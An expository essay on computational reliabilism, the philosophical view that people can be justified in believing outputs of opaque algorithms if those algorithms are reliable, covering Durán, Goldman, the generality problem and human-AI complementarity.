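# Computational reliabilism and its indicators of algorithmic reliability

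## Opaque algorithms, justified belief and reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is the view in the philosophy of science that a person can be justified in believing the output of an algorithm that nobody can inspect step by step, provided the algorithm is reliable. Roughly, an algorithm is reliable if its outputs are right most of the time. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed the view for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust*. These simulations calculate how a model of a system, such as a climate or an epidemic, behaves. Durán (2026) extends the view in *Beyond Transparency* to machine learning, in which a program adjusts its own parameters to fit data.

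Durán gives the example of a research team that in 2020 used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and scientific papers, to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19. The search picked out baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, and the team came to believe that it was a suitable treatment. The question is what justified that belief. Justification differs from truth, since a lucky guess is true but unjustified, and a careful measurement can justify a belief that turns out false.

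### Epistemic opacity

The difficulty with computers goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Two of his colleagues, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, thought that simulations raised few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys (2009) replied in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that computational science pushes people away from the centre of knowledge production, and that they must now evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities.

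Humphreys defined two kinds of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which here means those that matter to justifying the result. A process is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. Opacity is therefore relative to a person. Humphreys compares this to reading a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a certain step to accept the theorem and another finds the same step too trivial to count.

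The impossibility Humphreys has in mind is practical. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes a 2004 passage in which he imagines slowing a computation down until a human could examine each step. The computation would then no longer be opaque, but speed is the reason for using the computer, and a weather forecast is useless if it arrives long after the weather. Humphreys concluded that people must stop insisting on transparency in computational science, and left open what should replace it.

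Durán and Formanek reformulate these definitions in terms of justification. They treat the relevant elements of a process as steps of an argument, not necessarily a deductive one, that leads to the result. A person may fail to know these steps because the machine generates and discards them too fast for anyone to access, or because the person can access every step but cannot check them all against the rules. Durán and Formanek call a justification surveyable, a term borrowed from the philosophy of mathematics, if it is finite in length and someone can check it in a finite time. The length and time allowed depend on who is checking.

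In their final wording, a process is opaque to a person who lacks access to the steps of the justification "and" cannot survey them. Read strictly, this requires both failures. By their reasoning, though, one is enough, since a complete log of a computation would not give anyone its justification if nobody could read it through.

They also describe a case in which nothing is opaque. A programmer who understands the processor's logic circuits and the rest of the hardware writes a "hello world" program (one that only prints a greeting) in machine code, the instructions that the processor executes directly. This programmer can justify every step of the run without following each electrical signal. For example, someone who knows how a half-adder works (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) may treat its result as a single justified step. Such background knowledge reduces the number of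 steps to check, but only to a limited extent. If a processor carries out a billion operations a second and a person checks one each second, one second of computing takes more than thirty years to check.

Whether a process is essentially opaque depends on what "impossible" means, and Durán and Formanek consider several senses. Logical impossibility is too demanding, because a human being surveying a trillion steps involves no contradiction. Metaphysical impossibility would require an agreed account of human nature, and physical impossibility would require a choice of physical theory. They settle for a common-sense reading on which human beings have finite time, space and mental capacities. On that reading, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people.

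Machine learning adds a source of opacity that has little to do with speed. Humphreys later wrote of the "representational opacity" of deep neural networks, programs made of many layers of adjustable numerical weights. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains the term as meaning that people know little about how a network constructs its model in training, and that nobody can tell how the finished model represents the phenomenon being studied. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises a similar distinction by the philosopher Florian Boge, between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. If such a network were slowed down, an observer could confirm that each multiplication was correct and still have no idea what the numbers represented.

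### The sceptical argument

If justification requires the kind of survey that opacity rules out, a good deal of science is in trouble. Durán and Formanek's version of the worry comes to this:

1. A person is justified in believing the output of a computation only if that person can survey the steps that led to it.
2. No human being can survey the steps of most computations in science.
3. Therefore no human being is justified in believing the outputs of most computations in science.

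The conclusion is hard to accept because, as Durán and Formanek observe, researchers would have little reason to run simulations whose results they could not trust. But it follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must also reject a premise.

They compare the argument with an older puzzle about mathematics. Mathematicians believe statements about all the natural numbers although they cannot examine each one. They rely on methods such as mathematical induction, which proves a claim for the first number and shows that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. So something other than checking every case can evidently support a belief. But this raises the question of what justifies the method, which occupied the mathematicians who debated the foundations of their subject in the early twentieth century.

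One response is to reject the second premise. Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek discuss at length, argued in 2015 that well-architected software is not opaque, because its modular structure helps people find and correct errors. On this view, opacity is a symptom of bad engineering. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also produces opacity, because modules work by hiding information. A programmer who calls a module deliberately ignores details that are essential at a lower level. Newman is surely right that orderly code is easier to repair, but modularity does not show that anyone can survey what happens when the code runs.

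### Transparency

A more common response accepts the first premise in some form and tries to supply what it demands. Its proponents look for ways to make an algorithm's steps visible, or enough of them to support belief in the output. Durán calls this approach transparency, and his 2026 chapter gives it a formal definition. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output just in case two conditions hold:

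- someone or something shows, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm on which the output depended;
- the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm did take that path.

The system selected baricitinib using a knowledge graph, a network that records relations between diseases, genes and drugs. The graph shows that baricitinib inhibits AAK1, a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells, and also acts on other proteins relevant to infection and to signalling in the body, whereas rival drugs act on AAK1 alone. A member of the team can follow these links to explain why the system selected baricitinib over the other drugs.

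Other methods show the path indirectly. LIME, which dates from 2016, takes a single prediction from any classifier and fits a much simpler model to the classifier's behaviour near that case. If the classifier predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Nobody has surveyed the whole computation, so defenders of such methods must rely on a weaker premise than the one in the sceptical argument, namely that some view of the inner workings is enough. The second condition in Durán's definition also matters more here, because LIME's simple model is a stand-in and a reader needs grounds for thinking that it matches the original.

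*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes the faithfulness of an explanation from the reliability of the model it explains. A faithful explanation correctly describes what the model relies on, which is a fact about the software. The justification for using the model's outputs as evidence about the world comes from how well its past predictions have matched the phenomenon. An explanation may be correct that a flu classifier relied on sneezing and headache, even though the patient has a cold.

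Transparency is more useful than this case suggests. Durán acknowledges a broader version that adds knowledge of the patterns in the environment that the algorithm tracks. A doctor who knows how flu presents, for example, could use the list of symptoms to judge the prediction. Seeing how an algorithm reached an output can also discredit the output. Durán discusses a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of photos, and anyone who learned this would have good reason to stop trusting it. A reliabilist can accept all of this and still reject the first premise of the sceptical argument, that a person must see the algorithm's inner workings to be justified in believing its output.

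### Internalism and externalism

Whether one can drop that premise depends on what justification is, which internalists and externalists dispute. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, describes internalism as the attempt to explain justification by factors accessible to the believer's mind, such as experiences and reasons. The classic example is Descartes, who tested his beliefs from an armchair by looking for grounds to doubt them. Externalists hold that justification can also depend on facts the believer cannot access in this way. Vision is a good source of beliefs about nearby objects, but it would be a bad one in a world full of mirages, and nobody could tell by reflection alone which world they lived in. For externalists, two people could therefore have the same experiences while only one held justified beliefs, which internalists regard as a serious defect. *The Epistemological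 Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends an internalist standard and argues that reliability alone cannot explain how human knowledge accumulates, whereas reflective knowledge, in which people have access to the basis of their beliefs, can.

Durán uses "internal" and "external" differently. When he calls transparency internal and computational reliabilism external, he means internal or external to the algorithm. A reason can therefore be internal in the epistemologist's sense but external in his. For example, a scientist who has studied a program's record of past successes has a reason fully available to reflection, which should satisfy an internalist, even though that reason concerns nothing inside the program.

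### Goldman's process reliabilism

The leading externalist theory is process reliabilism, due to the American philosopher Alvin Goldman. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman began by asking what bad ways of forming beliefs have in common. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization tend to produce error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning produce beliefs that are generally true. Goldman proposed that justification depends on this difference, so that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

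On this theory, justification comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing it is one than someone who glimpses it from a great distance, because hasty looks at distant things mislead people more often. The process need not be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman gives no exact threshold because he considers the ordinary idea of justification vague. Deciding how broadly to describe the process is harder, and is known as the generality problem.

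Good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. For processes that start from other beliefs, Goldman therefore requires only that they be conditionally reliable, meaning that they yield mostly true beliefs when the starting beliefs are true. The conclusion is then justified only if the starting beliefs were justified too. The same caution applies to simulations, since a sound program can produce bad results from bad input data.

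Goldman denies that a person with a justified belief must know that it is justified or be able to defend it. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence may have long since forgotten that evidence and be unable to offer a justification, but the belief remains justified because of its history. If that is right, being unable to recite the steps behind a belief does not by itself make the belief unjustified, and the sceptical argument from opacity loses its first premise.

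In his 1979 theory, Goldman decided, with some hesitation, to count only events within the believer's nervous system as parts of a belief-forming process, which excludes calculations on a supercomputer. Computational reliabilism goes beyond that theory by putting the computer program in the place of the process.

To illustrate reliability, Durán and Formanek quote a passage about an espresso machine, which they credit to Goldman's 1979 paper. The passage comes instead from Goldman and Olsson's *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (2009), where it answers an objection by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. She had pointed out that a good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine, and argued that a true belief likewise gains nothing from a reliable source. Goldman and Olsson reply that if a reliable machine made today's good espresso and the owner still has the machine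 tomorrow, another good cup is more likely than if an unreliable machine had made the first one by luck.

In their second example, a driver on the way to Larissa, in Greece, relies on a navigation system at two forks in the road. The system gives the right direction at the first fork, and the driver believes it. The driver can expect the right direction at the second fork if the system is reliable, but not if the first answer was a fluke. This holds whether or not the driver understands how the system computes a route.

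Many philosophers think, though, that it matters whether the driver has any reason to trust the system. The best-known counterexample to Goldman's view is Laurence BonJour's from 1980, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts. Norman has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day it leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Simple process reliabilism implies that this belief is justified, but BonJour thinks it plainly is not. A person who accepts the outputs of an opaque program that is reliable, though nobody has grounds to think so, is in much the same position. Goldman later suggested that people judge such cases using mental lists of processes whose track records they have found good or bad, and that powers like Norman's are on the bad list. An unfamiliar algorithm is on neither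 list until somebody finds out how well it performs.

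## What computational reliabilism claims

Durán and Formanek narrow Goldman's theory to computer simulations. They hold that a person's belief about the results of a simulation is justified if the belief comes from a reliable simulation. A scientist who believes that the Arctic will warm because a reliable climate simulation shows it is justified in that belief, whether or not anyone could survey the computation.

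The proposition may also be general, for instance that the results are accurate for their intended use. General propositions fit the formula less well. A simulation can output a temperature, but a scientist's belief that its temperatures are accurate usually also results from comparing them with measurements.

On this account, a simulation is reliable if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek also carry over the espresso comparison, which ranks a reliable simulation above a lucky one but sets no minimum standard for reliability.

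### The later definition

The definition that Durán gives in the 2026 chapter has three parts:

- A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it.
- A reliable algorithmic system produces outputs that are true (or scientifically valid, or that represent the world) most of the time.
- To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the algorithm in accordance with a range of reliability indicators.

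Reliability indicators are the methods, metrics, practices and kinds of expertise used to credit an algorithm with reliability. The 2018 paper listed four. One combines verification, which checks that a program correctly carries out its mathematical model, with validation, which checks its results against the world. Another, robustness analysis, checks whether a result persists across models with different structures. The other two are the history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán has since added more and sorted them into types.

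The January 2025 preprint of Durán's chapter words the definition a little differently. It has "algorithm" where the published version has "algorithmic system", which includes the people and practices around the program. The published version also replaces the preprint's "true outputs" with a longer phrase, but this changes the meaning less than it seems to, because a footnote in the preprint already explained truth as being adequate for the purpose at hand. Finally, the preprint says that reliability is not assessed exclusively on the basis of high predictive accuracy. The published sentence drops "exclusively" and so denies that accuracy is a basis at all. This is probably an overstatement, since the same chapter lists high accuracy among the technical features that count in an algorithm's favour.

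The change from "if" in 2018 to "if and only if" has larger consequences. The first formula allowed other ways of being justified. Read literally, the later definition implies that nobody is justified in believing an unreliable algorithm's output, not even someone who has confirmed it by measurement. It also omits the condition that the belief must result from the algorithm. Someone who believed a forecast because of a horoscope would therefore count as justified if a reliable program had issued the same forecast. Durán can hardly intend either result. Restricting the definition to beliefs held because the algorithm gave the output avoids both.

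### Two steps of justification

Suppose a doctoral student runs a laboratory's epidemic simulation and comes to believe that cases will peak in March. If the simulation is reliable, the belief is justified, even if the student has never asked how anyone tested the program. This is first-order justification. If a reviewer asks why anybody should rely on the simulation and the student answers that it is reliable, that new claim needs its own reasons, such as how well the simulation matched earlier epidemics. Those reasons provide second-order justification, which is justification for believing that the simulation is reliable.

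Durán and Formanek separate these two steps using the JJ principle, which says that a method yields justified belief only if using that method is itself justified. They drop the principle at the first step. If they kept it there, the student would need to justify using the simulation before believing anything it showed, and opacity would again be an obstacle. They bring the principle back at the second step, so a researcher who considers a verification procedure reliable has to give reasons for thinking so.

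Goldman's theory has no second step of this kind, and Durán and Formanek give two reasons for departing from it. The first is that the methods used to judge a simulation reliable may themselves be opaque or faulty. Their example is simulations of the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which start from a random distribution. If the random number generator produces a pattern instead, nobody can trust the results, however good the rest of the simulation is. Trust in a simulation therefore depends on a chain of reliable processes, and they leave open where that chain ends. They also think process reliabilism cannot explain why scientists put so much work into verification, validation and robustness analysis, or how to judge the strength of these methods.

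The second reason is partly unfair to Goldman. A process reliabilist can say that researchers test programs to find out which ones to use. The belief that a program is reliable is then justified, like any other belief, if a reliable process, such as a well-designed test, produced it. But process reliabilism lacks any account of which tests are good. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán (2023) draws a similar contrast, saying that process reliabilism assumes that the belief-forming method is reliable, whereas computational reliabilism looks for the indicators for crediting an algorithm with reliability. On that description, computational reliabilism mostly adds practical guidance and leaves Goldman's account of justification unchanged.

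Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, call the outcome a hybrid of external and internal justification. The first step is external because a reliable process justifies the belief whether or not anyone knows that the process is reliable. The second is internal because it requires reasons that a person can state. They think this second demand makes sense only if the theory is meant to guide people who must decide what to trust. Their example is KIARA, a project to develop a rescue robot for hazards such as dirty bombs. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to its AI components, and nobody fully knows how well they checked their work. A police officer who sends the robot into a suspected bomb laboratory cannot directly tell whether it is in fact reliable, and so needs reasons to trust it.

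On the hybrid view, Norman, BonJour's reliable clairvoyant, is justified at the first step in believing that the President is in New York. At the second step, he has no answer if someone asks why he relies on clairvoyance. This is a problem with Norman's position, but BonJour objected to the belief itself. Durán and Formanek could meet his objection by requiring success at the second step for justification at the first, and their remark that the sources of reliability "must be shown to be reliable" suggests this requirement. But the JJ principle would then apply to every belief in an output, which is what they introduced the two steps to avoid.

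### Frequency and propensity

The phrase "most of the time" can refer to what has happened or to what would happen. A frequency version of reliabilism defines an algorithm's reliability as the share of its outputs that are true over a long run of use. A propensity version defines it as the algorithm's tendency to give true outputs, including in cases that never arise. A program that nobody has run yet has no frequency of true outputs, though it may already have a strong tendency to produce them. Another program may have been right on all three of its runs so far and still have only a weak tendency to give true outputs.

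Durán and Formanek mentioned both the frequency and propensity versions in 2018. In the 2023 manuscript, Durán called computational reliabilism a frequentist approach. The 2025 preprint and the 2026 chapter prefer the propensity version. They follow the philosopher William Alston, who held that a method is reliable if it would usually deliver favourable results over an appropriate range of cases. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, likewise call computational reliabilism a "dispositional theory".

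Durán regards the choice between frequency and propensity as unproblematic for the purposes of the chapter, but it changes how a track record bears on reliability. On the frequency version, a long record of success is a large part of what reliability consists in, whereas on the propensity version it is only evidence of a tendency and can mislead if the past cases were unusually easy. The 2026 chapter does not apply this distinction consistently. It says that if failures continue, the "relative propensity" shifts and the algorithm becomes unreliable, which closely matches a sentence about relative frequency in the 2023 manuscript. Failures lower a frequency but not a tendency. Unless the program or its surroundings have changed, they show that the tendency was weaker than people had thought.

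### Are the indicators part of reliability or evidence of it?

The third part of Durán's definition says that an algorithm is reliable only if people built and maintained it in accordance with indicators. On a constitutive reading, this history is part of what reliability is. On an evidential reading, reliability is only the tendency to give true outputs, and the indicators are evidence of that tendency. This reading allows that indicators often also help make an algorithm reliable, as when a verification test exposes a bug and a programmer fixes it.

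Two invented cases show where the readings differ. In the first, a hobbyist trains a neural network on river levels, and by luck it predicts floods correctly 98 times in 100 and would do so on any river in the region. Nobody has tested the network, no hydrologist has looked at it, and the hobbyist kept no notes. The network is reliable on the evidential reading, so a neighbour who believes its warnings is justified, even though nobody yet has grounds for calling it reliable. On the constitutive reading, it is not reliable and the neighbour's belief is unjustified.

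In the second case, a hospital uses a program to predict which patients will react badly to a drug. Its developers verified the code, validated the predictions against the best available records and found the results robust across several models. Earlier versions appeared to work well, and specialists endorse the current one. But the laboratories that supplied the records all used the same faulty test, and the program is usually wrong. On the evidential reading, the program is unreliable and the evidence in its favour is misleading. It is also unreliable on the constitutive reading if that reading requires mostly true outputs in addition to the indicators. If the indicators alone constitute reliability, the program is reliable even though it is usually wrong, and the theory no longer preserves Goldman's connection between justification and truth.

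The sensible verdict is that the hospital's program is unreliable. But then, according to the theory, the doctors are not justified in believing its predictions, even though they have excellent reasons to believe that it is reliable. Internalists will see this as a reason to reject the theory. An externalist can reply that the doctors are blameless, which is different from being justified.

Durán's writings support both readings. The 2018 paper presents the four items as sources for attributing reliability, and people can attribute a property to something that lacks it. The 2026 chapter calls indicators "markers" of competence. Durán and Pozzi warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which researchers with only a few indicators reach an assessment they would probably have revised if they had had them all. These passages suggest that indicators are evidence of reliability, although a defender of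 the constitutive reading could say that the missing indicators were part of the reliability the researchers failed to see.

Other passages treat indicators as constitutive of reliability. In the final pages of his 2026 chapter, Durán writes that to be reliable "means" that people specify, code, use and maintain the algorithm with indicators suited to its purpose, without mentioning true outputs. The preprint's abstract defined a reliable algorithm in almost the same words. The published abstract says instead that indicators determine reliability, which is ambiguous because "determine" can mean either "settle" or "find out".

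Durán discusses a real case similar to the hobbyist's network. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure. This score is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen photo from one group above a randomly chosen one from the other, but Durán takes it to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photos.

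Durán nevertheless considers the network unreliable, because it has no connection to the body of research on crime. On the evidential reading, one could also reach this verdict by doubting that the network would do as well on other people's faces, and Durán raises this doubt. But he also holds that, no matter how accurate the network was, Wu and Zhang would have no justification for believing that someone is a criminal. That goes beyond the evidential reading, on which the network would be reliable if it were accurate across the appropriate range of faces.

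Taken literally, then, the 2026 definition requires a reliable algorithm both to be right most of the time and to have the proper history. The 2018 formula fits the evidential reading better. Durán does not choose between the two readings. The published chapter says that indicators either possess a property that confers reliability or serve as means of conferring it, and disclaims any strong metaphysical commitment. Critics have noticed that the question is left open. The first of three challenges in Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) concerns "reliability-crediting properties" and how warrant passes from one thing to another.

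Requiring both conditions has limited appeal for anyone who sides with BonJour about Norman. It denies that the hobbyist's neighbour is justified, but that would change if hydrologists in another country tested the network thoroughly and adopted it. The neighbour's belief would then be justified, even if the neighbour never heard of this and had no more reason to trust the network than before. The evidential reading also fits the two-step structure better. On that reading, first-order justification depends on how well the algorithm tracks the truth, and the indicators provide the reasons that a person needs at the second step.

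### From simulations to medicine

The first major extension of the view beyond simulations was to medical AI. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine dose-AI, a system that calculates chemotherapy doses for different types of cancer and that no doctor can survey. They apply the 2018 account to it almost unchanged. On this account, medical staff are justified in believing a dose is right because it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time.

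They also argue that transparency cannot do this job. A second program that explains the first, as LIME does, may be just as opaque, and checking the second with a third would raise the same question. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks justification must come from seeing the inner workings. It is weaker against a reliabilist, who can accept the explanation if the program that produces it is reliable.

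That may be why Durán and Jongsma count transparency as an additional indicator. Their wording is puzzling, because they say that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable, yet write in their abstract that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. The two statements are consistent only if "necessary" means something weaker, such as helpful. Durán and Jongsma keep the four indicators from 2018 and give most weight to expert knowledge, because medicine relies heavily on expert judgement and the same system can be more reliable in one hospital than in another.

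Durán and Jongsma think that a justified belief in an algorithm's result is necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to act on it. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because the side effects of antibiotics are proportionate only if the baby develops the infection. Both groups can accept the prediction and say they are putting safety first. Treating at once risks giving antibiotics to babies who would never have fallen ill, while waiting risks treating an infection too late.

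The doctors would face the same choice even if they could follow every step of the computation, so opacity is not the source of this disagreement. Durán and Jongsma also reject the idea that opacity relieves doctors of responsibility. Doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though many of them could not fully explain how the scanners work.

Durán and Jongsma do worry about systems that leave patients no choice. An algorithm might rank treatments by how much they extend life, even when a particular patient cares more about avoiding suffering. They therefore want such systems to offer several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, for doctor and patient to discuss. The same worry applies to dose-AI, because a higher dose may control a tumour better but also make the patient sicker, so the right dose depends partly on what the patient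 is willing to endure.

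## Which process must be reliable, and over which cases

An algorithm's reliability concerns how well it performs across many cases, but a person who believes one of its outputs relies on it in a single case. Baker-Hytch (2018), in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, explains why this is a problem using the example of Jim, who hears the oven timer and comes to believe that dinner is ready. The process that led to his belief happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process, such as hearing an oven timer or picking up signals from domestic appliances, can have one. Jim's process belongs to both of these types, and their success rates may differ. Reliabilists must therefore say which type's success rate counts, and this is the generality problem.

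Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that a solution to the generality problem must meet three conditions. It must follow a general rule, agree with sound judgements about which beliefs are justified, and not rely on notions from outside reliabilism, such as the strength of a person's evidence.

### One program with several success rates

Suppose a hospital tests a program that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. Of the 10,000 photographs in the test, 9,500 show common conditions, and the program diagnoses 9,310 of these correctly (98%). The other 500 show rare conditions, and it diagnoses 300 of these correctly (60%). Overall, it is right in 9,610 cases, or 96.1%.

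Suppose a doctor believes the program's diagnosis of a patient who has one of the rare conditions, and that a process must be right at least 90% of the time to justify a belief. The doctor's belief is justified if the relevant process is believing this program, but unjustified if the process is believing this program about rare conditions. The doctor may be unable to tell whether the patient has a rare condition, because the doctor was relying on the program for the diagnosis.

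The lower figure seems the right one. Anyone who knew both the test results and the patient's condition would be foolish to rely on the 96.1%. The 96.1% figure also depends on the mix of patients. In a specialist clinic where half the patients had rare conditions, the same program would be right only 79% of the time, even though its accuracy on each kind of case was unchanged.

But the narrowing has to stop before it reaches a single photograph. If the program always gives the same answer to the same photograph, its success rate on that photograph is either 100% or 0%. Every true belief would then be justified and every false one unjustified, so reliability would add nothing to truth.

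### Buijsman's restricted range

Durán's 2026 chapter requires good results over an "appropriate range of cases" but gives no rule for finding that range. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that the range must be much smaller than all the cases a system could meet. He considers users who believe an AI system's output and know nothing else about the case. He argues that virtually every machine-learning system is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs. Many possible images, for example, are meaningless static, which an image classifier will usually still assign to some category. Classifiers can also fail on realistic images. Alcorn and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network which recognised vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions misclassified 97% of their possible poses, for example mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough.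 Yet people seem able to form justified beliefs with such systems when they use them on the sort of input the systems handle well.

One could answer that overturned buses are rare, so they would barely affect a success rate weighted by how often each case comes up. Another of Buijsman's examples is harder to answer this way. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that classify gender from photographs. Accuracy was around 99% for white men but as low as 65.3% for the group with the worst results. Neither group is unusual, and an average over everyone hides the difference. Buijsman thinks a user can be justified in believing the output about a white man's face even if the program is unreliable for the population as a whole.

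The obvious objection is that this only describes the process more narrowly. Instead of measuring one process over fewer cases, a reliabilist could say that the relevant process is believing this program about white men's faces. Buijsman agrees that this is possible in theory, but argues that it fits badly with the existing accounts of how to sort processes into types:

- Juan Comesaña sorts processes by the evidence on which a belief rests. The user's evidence is always that the AI gave this output, whoever is in the photograph.
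- Olsson and Jönsson use the description that ordinary people would give. They would probably say that the user believed the computer.
- Jack Lyons looks at the steps of a person's mental processing and the variables that affect them. For eyesight this yields narrow types, since lighting changes how the brain processes a scene. But a user who sees only the output processes it in the same way for every face.
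- James Beebe divides processes by every factor that makes a statistical difference to whether the belief is true. This would separate the groups of faces, but Dutant and Olsson argue that the division continues until each type contains only true beliefs or only false ones.

In Lyons's example of such narrowing, someone who multiplies numbers by adding them gets 2 × 2 right and nearly everything else wrong. Restricting the process to smaller and smaller numbers raises its success rate, until only 2 × 2 is left and the method looks perfect.

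This reply shows that the user's psychology does not determine which cases are relevant. It gives weaker support for preferring a restricted range to a narrow type, because a range can also shrink to a single case. Buijsman prevents this by requiring a minimum size and by forbidding anyone to choose the range according to where the process succeeds. A defender of narrow types could adopt both rules. The two approaches would then give the same verdict on the doctor's belief, and defenders of each would still need to explain which cases belong together.

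Buijsman's own answer limits the range of cases by content and by input. If a system reports a hammer, the relevant cases are those in which it reports a hammer and those in which there is one, so the hammers it misses also count. The inputs must also resemble the actual one, with only plausible changes, such as a somewhat broader face but not a third eye. Finally, success over this range must not be accidental. Buijsman connects this condition with how the system was trained, but leaves a full account of accidental success for later work.

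He prefers this to Peter Graham's proposal that a process need only be reliable in normal circumstances. Training data may leave out normal cases, and the designers' intentions are a poor guide to what a system can do. The language model GPT-3 handled many more tasks than its designers expected.

For the skin program, Buijsman's proposal works well if rare conditions look different from common ones. The patient's photograph then belongs with the 500 rare cases, and the doctor's belief is unjustified. But a rare disease may closely resemble a common one, which could be why the program confuses them. If similarity is measured by comparing pixels, the photograph falls among the common cases and the doctor's belief counts as justified. The limit on content does not help when the program wrongly names the common disease, since most of its reports of that disease are true. Deciding which cases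 are alike can therefore take medical knowledge as well as a measure of distance between images.

Durán treats Buijsman's question as one about method and distinguishes it from his own concern with justification. A case in the same 2025 article suggests that the two are hard to separate. NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn because her record included prescriptions for her pets. Durán comments that the system was reliable for all other cases but not for her. One person is too few for a useful success rate, and the same error could affect anyone whose pets' prescriptions appear under their own name. Whether a doctor was justified in believing the flag depends on whether reliability is measured over all patients or only over these pet owners.

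### The person who reads the output

So far the process has been the program plus a user who believes whatever it outputs. Durán and Formanek identify the reliable process with the computer simulation alone. Schmidt and Blatt object that a belief also depends on how a person interprets the result. In their example, a robot's display labels an object "door, 100%", where the number is a confidence score calculated by the program. An inexperienced user may conclude that the object is beyond reasonable doubt a door, while someone who knows the system's limitations will be more cautious. Schmidt and Blatt infer that the same output can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable process for another. They call the success rate of the whole process "human-computer reliability" and that of the system by itself "computer reliability".

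The example is not quite as strong as they suggest, because the two users may hold different beliefs, one that the object is certainly a door and the other that it probably is. Their case of the KIARA rescue robot is better. The robot's radiation map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory radiation may come from other sources. A trained police officer knows when to disregard the map, while an untrained one believes it everywhere, even where a mistake could be deadly. On Schmidt and Blatt's view, such high stakes also raise the success rate that justification requires.

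With such training, a doctor who recognised all 500 rare cases and set aside the skin program's answers to them would believe only the other 9,500 outputs, of which 98% are right. A doctor who believed every output would be right 96.1% of the time. The first doctor would then be slightly better justified, even about a common rash for which both accepted the same diagnosis. This follows from judging a belief by the general tendency of the process behind it.

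Durán has moved in this direction in a footnote to the 2025 article, where he remarks that the process is broader than the algorithm as a logical and mathematical object, and includes the social, technical and scientific context in which people design, use and maintain the algorithm. Schmidt and Blatt welcome the remark but point out that he does not develop its consequences. One consequence is that the generality problem gets harder. Staff training, maintenance and working conditions all vary, so including them creates new ways of describing the process, each with its own success rate.

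### Human-AI teams

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) develops the broader view for prediction tasks, treating the interaction between a human and an AI system as the process. The task, the AI system and the protocol (the rules for how the human consults the AI and uses its answer) stay fixed, while the cases and possibly the people vary. On the paper's definition, the believer is now a third party, such as a patient or a regulator, who is justified in believing that the team's output is adequate for the task if and only if a reliable human-AI interaction produced it.

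A team achieves complementarity on a set of cases if it makes less error than the human alone and less error than the AI alone. Writing *L* for the error, or loss, the condition is *L*(team) < min{*L*(human), *L*(AI)}. Checking it requires a record of what the human and the AI would each have answered, in addition to the team's answer and the truth. With invented figures for a doctor who works with the skin program, the results might look like this:

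| Cases | Program alone | Doctor alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 common | 98% right | 94% right | 99% right |
| 500 rare | 60% right | 80% right | 69% right |
| All 10,000 | 96.1% right | 93.3% right | 97.5% right |

The team achieves complementarity overall, with 250 errors against 390 for the program alone and 670 for the doctor alone. On rare conditions, however, the program leads the doctor into errors, and patients would do better with the doctor alone. Ferrario and colleagues warn that overall gains can hide such failures, and they want results reported for subgroups as well.

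They use past complementarity as an indicator of the team's reliability, and describe it as evidence of reliability rather than part of what reliability is. Complementarity is not necessary for reliability. A human who simply deferred to an AI that makes no mistakes would form a very reliable team with it, even though no team can beat such an AI. Complementarity is also not sufficient, since a team that is right 50% of the time achieves it if its members are right only 40% and 45% of the time on their own.

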